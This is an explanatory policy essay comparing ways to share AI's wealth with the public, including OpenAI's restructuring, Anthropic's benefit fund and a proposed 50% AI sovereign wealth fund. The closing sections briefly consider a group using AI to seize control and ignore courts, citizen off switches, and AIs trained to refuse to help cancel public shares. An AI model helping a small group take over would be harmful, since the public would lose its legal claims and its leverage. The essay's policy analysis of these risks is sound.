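In May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace capped returns with ordinary shares. Sam Altman said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a market with many strong competitors. Investors were also pressing for the change. SoftBank, the largest new investor, had reserved the right to invest less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. In October 2025 the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15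 years.

Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old limits would have let investors and employees take $500 billion in total:

| Total for OpenAI to distribute | Charity's part under the cap | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
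| $100 trillion | $99.5 trillion | $26 trillion |

In this example, the shares are worth more to the charity as long as the total stays below about $676 billion. Under the cap, the charity would have received far more than the shares would give it if OpenAI had come to own much of the world economy, the situation its founders designed the cap for. The right to extra shares may narrow the difference.

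OpenAI and its investors could abandon the cap because they were the only parties to it. The intended beneficiaries, all of humanity, had no vote and could not sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have sued on the public's behalf. Instead, they negotiated conditions, including the foundation's right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and let the restructuring go ahead.

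The foundation's stake is harder to undo than the cap was. The foundation is a charity, so its directors can't hand the stake back to investors without risking a lawsuit from an attorney general. They can sell it, though, and the company can shrink the foundation's percentage by issuing new shares. The foundation is also a weak check on the company, because almost the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect.

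### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own plan in October 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public. Under the plan, described in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups directly, and Anthropic mentions the instability AI could cause for workers.

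The stock market valued Anthropic at a record $1.5 trillion on its debut, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Five per cent of that is $75 billion, enough for a single payment of about $220 to every American or $9 to everyone in the world. How much the extra 2% steps could add depends on how Anthropic counts them. If its value rose tenfold and each step required a 50% rise from the last, there would be five steps and the fund could reach 15%. If each step instead required a rise of half the baseline, there would be 18 steps and the fund could reach 41%. In both cases, the board could decide to add nothing.

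The seven co-founders have separately said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the first sale. The company also matches any shares that employees pledge. About half of employees take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic estimates that all these commitments total roughly 20% of its shares. Hardly any of the money has reached anyone yet, and Pollard notes that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

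It is unclear whether stockholders have voted on the fund. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported on 21 October that the company was still seeking approval and had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money. On 22 November, after trading had begun, Pollard still described the 5% as something Anthropic "plans to dedicate". The founders now hold a special share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, so they can approve the fund alone if the vote is an ordinary one and has not yet happened.

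Anthropic might be able to undo the fund almost as easily as create it. The fund's shares would go to a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. A charity might find it difficult to pay cash to workers who had lost their jobs but were not poor. But a charity must keep using its assets for charitable purposes, while the sole owner of an ordinary company can normally change the company's purpose, or close it and take back its assets. Anthropic could give up that power in the fund's founding documents. Until it does, or until the fund pays someone, nobody outside Anthropic has a right to the shares.

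The decision would rest with very few people. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and that the founders choose the other three through their special share. The trustees choose their own successors. They have no financial stake in the company, which may make them more willing than most directors to protect the fund. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

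Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue them for failing to do so. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the company has wide freedom to decide what counts as a benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when benefiting the public becomes costly. Giving away 5% of the company is not yet that test, because Anthropic is raising more money than it can quickly spend.

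The founders' pledges depend on seven individuals. Any of them could make their pledge irreversible by transferring the shares to a charity now, but the charity would still choose who received the money.

### From gifts to machines with an off switch

Laws can give people a firmer claim than a company's promise does. Trammell and Ho rank schemes by how much control over capital they give people, and place a universal basic income just above philanthropy. The government pays everyone cash, but people can influence the machines that earn the money only by voting for politicians who can tax and regulate the machines' owners.

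A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets on behalf of the public, gives the state somewhat more control. The state can vote as a shareholder as well as pass laws. If the company moved abroad, the state might no longer be able to tax it but would still receive dividends.

Universal basic capital goes further by giving each citizen income-producing assets, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. Citizens can then vote as shareholders and collect dividends without going through the state. The United States already has a very small version under a 2025 law, which puts $1,000 in a stock fund for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. Nobody can touch the money until the child is 18. By then it would grow to about $3,400 if shares return 7% a year, or about $26,600 at the 20% a year that some economists imagine after full automation.

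At the far end of the ordering, each citizen would own particular machines and have a device that could direct them, shut them down or destroy them. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and that installing such devices on essential infrastructure could be extremely dangerous. They include it because workers are about to lose the power to shut down part of the economy by going on strike, and the devices would let them keep that power after nobody needed their labour.

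The ordering is only a rough guide. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund using its votes aggressively could give people more say over companies than millions of small shareholders who never voted.

They also give three reasons why governments might not want to pay people cash and let them choose whether to buy shares. Many people might spend all the cash because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who own nothing, by preventing a few rich owners from dominating politics. Finally, a large fund can invest more cheaply than individuals and buy stakes in private companies that are closed to them.

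Past distributions of shares suggest that the right to sell them matters a lot. In the early 1990s, Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers for very little, and a small number of businessmen ended up owning much of Russian industry. In the United States, by contrast, a 1971 law settling Alaska Natives' land claims restricted sales. It created corporations that received 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, and gave most of the roughly 80,000 people eligible 100 shares each, which they could not sell for 20 years. Before the ban ran out, Congress extended it for any corporation whose shareholders did not vote to lift it, and Native families still own these corporations. Their dividends vary widely, because the corporations differ in what they own and how well they invest.

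### Half of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, now before Congress, in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest American AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders argues that the public should own part of AI because it rests on humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people.

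If a company had 100 shares, for example, it could issue 100 new ones to the fund. The fund would then own half the company, and each old share's claim on profits would be halved. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them so that the public received its half of the AI business.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a proposed fund managed by a seven-member commission, which would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that would hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would pay dividends to the public, and some of its money could go to housing and other public needs.

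Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which is about $20,400 for each of 343 million Americans. What people would receive depends on how much the fund pays out each year:

| Paid out each year | Total | Per person | Per family of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $210 billion | $610 | $2,450 |
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,020 | $4,080 |
| 10% | $700 billion | $2,040 | $8,160 |

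The office proposes 5%. An extra $4,080 would help many families, but nobody could live on it. The official poverty line for an American living alone is about $16,000 a year. To pay everyone that much at 5%, the fund would have to grow almost 16-fold, to about $110 trillion. That could happen if AI took over most of the economy, which is also when people would most need the money.

People in other countries would get nothing. If the fund shared the same $350 billion among everyone in the world, each person would receive $42.

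The payments might also use up the fund's ownership. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends, and Mowshowitz warns investors not to expect any from Anthropic. A fund that received no dividends would have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake in the companies would shrink from 50% to 18% after 20 years and to less than 4% after 50. But if share prices rose by 10% a year, each payment would still be 4.5% larger than the last, so people would feel steadily richer even as the fund lost most of its votes.

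### The case against the bill

Existing shareholders, including ordinary savers, would pay for the fund. Someone with $50,000 in a retirement account, $10,000 of it in the affected companies, would lose $5,000 at once and gain about $1,000 a year, so she would be ahead after five years. A founder with $100 billion of shares would lose $50 billion and never make it back.

A tax on companies that already exist does little to discourage investment if investors are certain it will never be repeated. But no Congress can bind the next one. An investor who expects $100 to grow to $120, but sees a one-in-three chance of a second 50% tax, can expect only $100 back on average and has no reason to invest. AI companies are unusually exposed to such fears because they need so much outside money. Anthropic's stock sale raised about $117 billion, and the company has promised to spend roughly $900 billion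 over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Zinner.

A more gradual scheme might frighten investors less. Under Altman's proposal, large companies would give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their value each year. The fund would still reach half ownership, but only after about 28 years. Investors could plan for this, and the scheme would cover companies that do not exist yet. But people might lose the power to insist on the scheme before the fund had built up.

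The $7 trillion figure could change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*) and at $88.91 on the second. The roughly 847 million shares intended for Anthropic's own fund lost about $7 billion between those two closes. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office argues that the companies would bear any loss in their value and the government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the public would still receive less. If AI shares fell by half, a 5% payment would drop from $1,020 to $510.

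Collecting the tax in shares avoids one difficulty of most wealth taxes. Half of a company's shares can be collected without anyone agreeing on their price, and no owner has to find cash. Separating AI from the rest of a company would be much harder. Google, for example, uses AI in its search engine, maps and advertising. If it had to spin off its AI business, it could first sign a contract that let the rest of Google use the models cheaply for decades, and much of the profit would stay out of the public's reach.

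Control over the companies raises the most serious doubts, because the commission might have too little power or too much. At Anthropic, all the ordinary shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote, and the trust elects most of the board. The law would have to override arrangements like these to give the commission real influence. With that influence, however, a president with four loyal commissioners could sway every leading AI company in the country at once, which would make it easier for a small group to seize control of the technology. The bipartisan list and Senate confirmation would make this harder but not impossible.

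The fund could also weaken competition and regulation. An owner of half of every leading company gains when those companies stop undercutting one another, so customers might lose part of their dividends to higher prices. Voters who received a yearly cheque from AI companies might also resist laws that slowed those companies down. Sanders himself wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). A pause would probably shrink the dividend he has proposed.

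Courts could also strike down the tax. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which is impractical for a tax on shares. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a tax on wealth is direct. Owners would probably also argue that the government was taking their property without paying for it.

### What the public wants and what Congress could pass

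Americans' support for sharing AI's gains seems to depend on who would pay. In a 2018 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48% favoured a basic income for workers who lost their jobs to AI. Of those supporters, 80% wanted companies to pay higher taxes for it, while only 46% were willing to pay more themselves. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2020 about giving every adult citizen $1,000 a month, without mentioning AI, 54% were against it. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and neither included a question about public ownership. They suggest that a scheme funded by AI companies would be more popular than one funded by higher personal taxes, but they are poor evidence of public support for the Sanders bill.

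The November 2026 elections improved the bill's chances only a little. Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, will be in the Senate majority from January, Gioino notes, but there is no majority for taking half of America's most valuable companies. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A special procedure for budget laws lets a tax pass with a simple majority, but it excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, so the commission's voting powers and the forced break-ups might have to come out. President Trump could veto whatever was left, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

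Public ownership has some support on the right. Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, and six months later his government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in exchange for grants. A smaller stake might therefore be possible sooner than Sanders's 50%, if companies got something they wanted in return, such as building permits or public contracts.

### Which promises would outlast people's leverage

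A promise can fail in several ways, and some designs are good at preventing one kind of failure but useless against another.

| Design | If the company changes its mind | If a later government wants the money | If whoever controls the AI ignores the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that the company owns | The company can redirect it | The government can tax it | Fails |
| Windfall Clause | Holds if someone with a right to sue wants the money paid | A new law could cancel it | Fails |
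| Basic income | The company has no say | An ordinary vote can end it | Fails |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The company has no say | A constitution can protect the savings | Fails |
| Universal basic capital | The company has no say | The government must take property from millions of voters | Fails, unless powerful owners hold the same shares |
| Machines that citizens can switch off | The company has no say | Citizens can resist | Holds while the switches work and cover most machines |

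As long as courts and elections work, universal basic capital is probably the most durable of the purely legal designs. A government that wants to save money can trim a basic income in next year's budget, much as Alaska's governor once halved the oil dividend. But taking shares out of people's own accounts would be confiscation, and every owner would notice. The design would be more durable if owners could not sell their shares or borrow against them, as with the Alaska Native corporations.

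None of these legal claims can force a self-sufficient group to pay if it also controls the machines that enforce the law. The public might still be safer if it held the same kind of shares as owners who had leverage over the group. Amazon and Google, which make chips for Anthropic, together hold more than a quarter of its stock, and other companies that make its chips hold some too. If citizens owned the same class of shares, a group that cancelled the whole class would also be taking its suppliers' shares. It could cancel only the citizens' shares, but the suppliers might object for fear of being next. This protection would last only as long as the group needed those suppliers.

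Off switches are the only design in the table that gives people new leverage, but economic growth could quickly make them irrelevant. Suppose every machine had a switch today, the number of machines doubled each year, and the controlling group left switches out of the new ones. Citizens could shut down half of the machines after one year, 3% after five and 0.1% after ten. The group would have a strong reason to leave out the switches secretly, so inspectors would have to check new machines as they were built, and someone would have to be able to stop a factory that refused to comply.

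Another way to protect the public's shares would be to train the AI that runs court records, banks and the police to refuse to help anyone cancel those shares. A ruler could then not cancel them just by giving an order. Whoever could retrain the AI could remove this refusal, so retraining would need the consent of several independent bodies, and the AI would have to refuse to work around them. All of this requires developers to be able to give a model a commitment and be sure the model will keep it, which they cannot yet do.

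Legal promises may be most useful to a group that means well today. The current leaders of a company or country may want to share, but they cannot know who will replace them. If they give shares to millions of people before AI makes those people's work unnecessary, successors who don't want to share would have to take the shares back, and voters, courts and other shareholders might still be strong enough to stop them.
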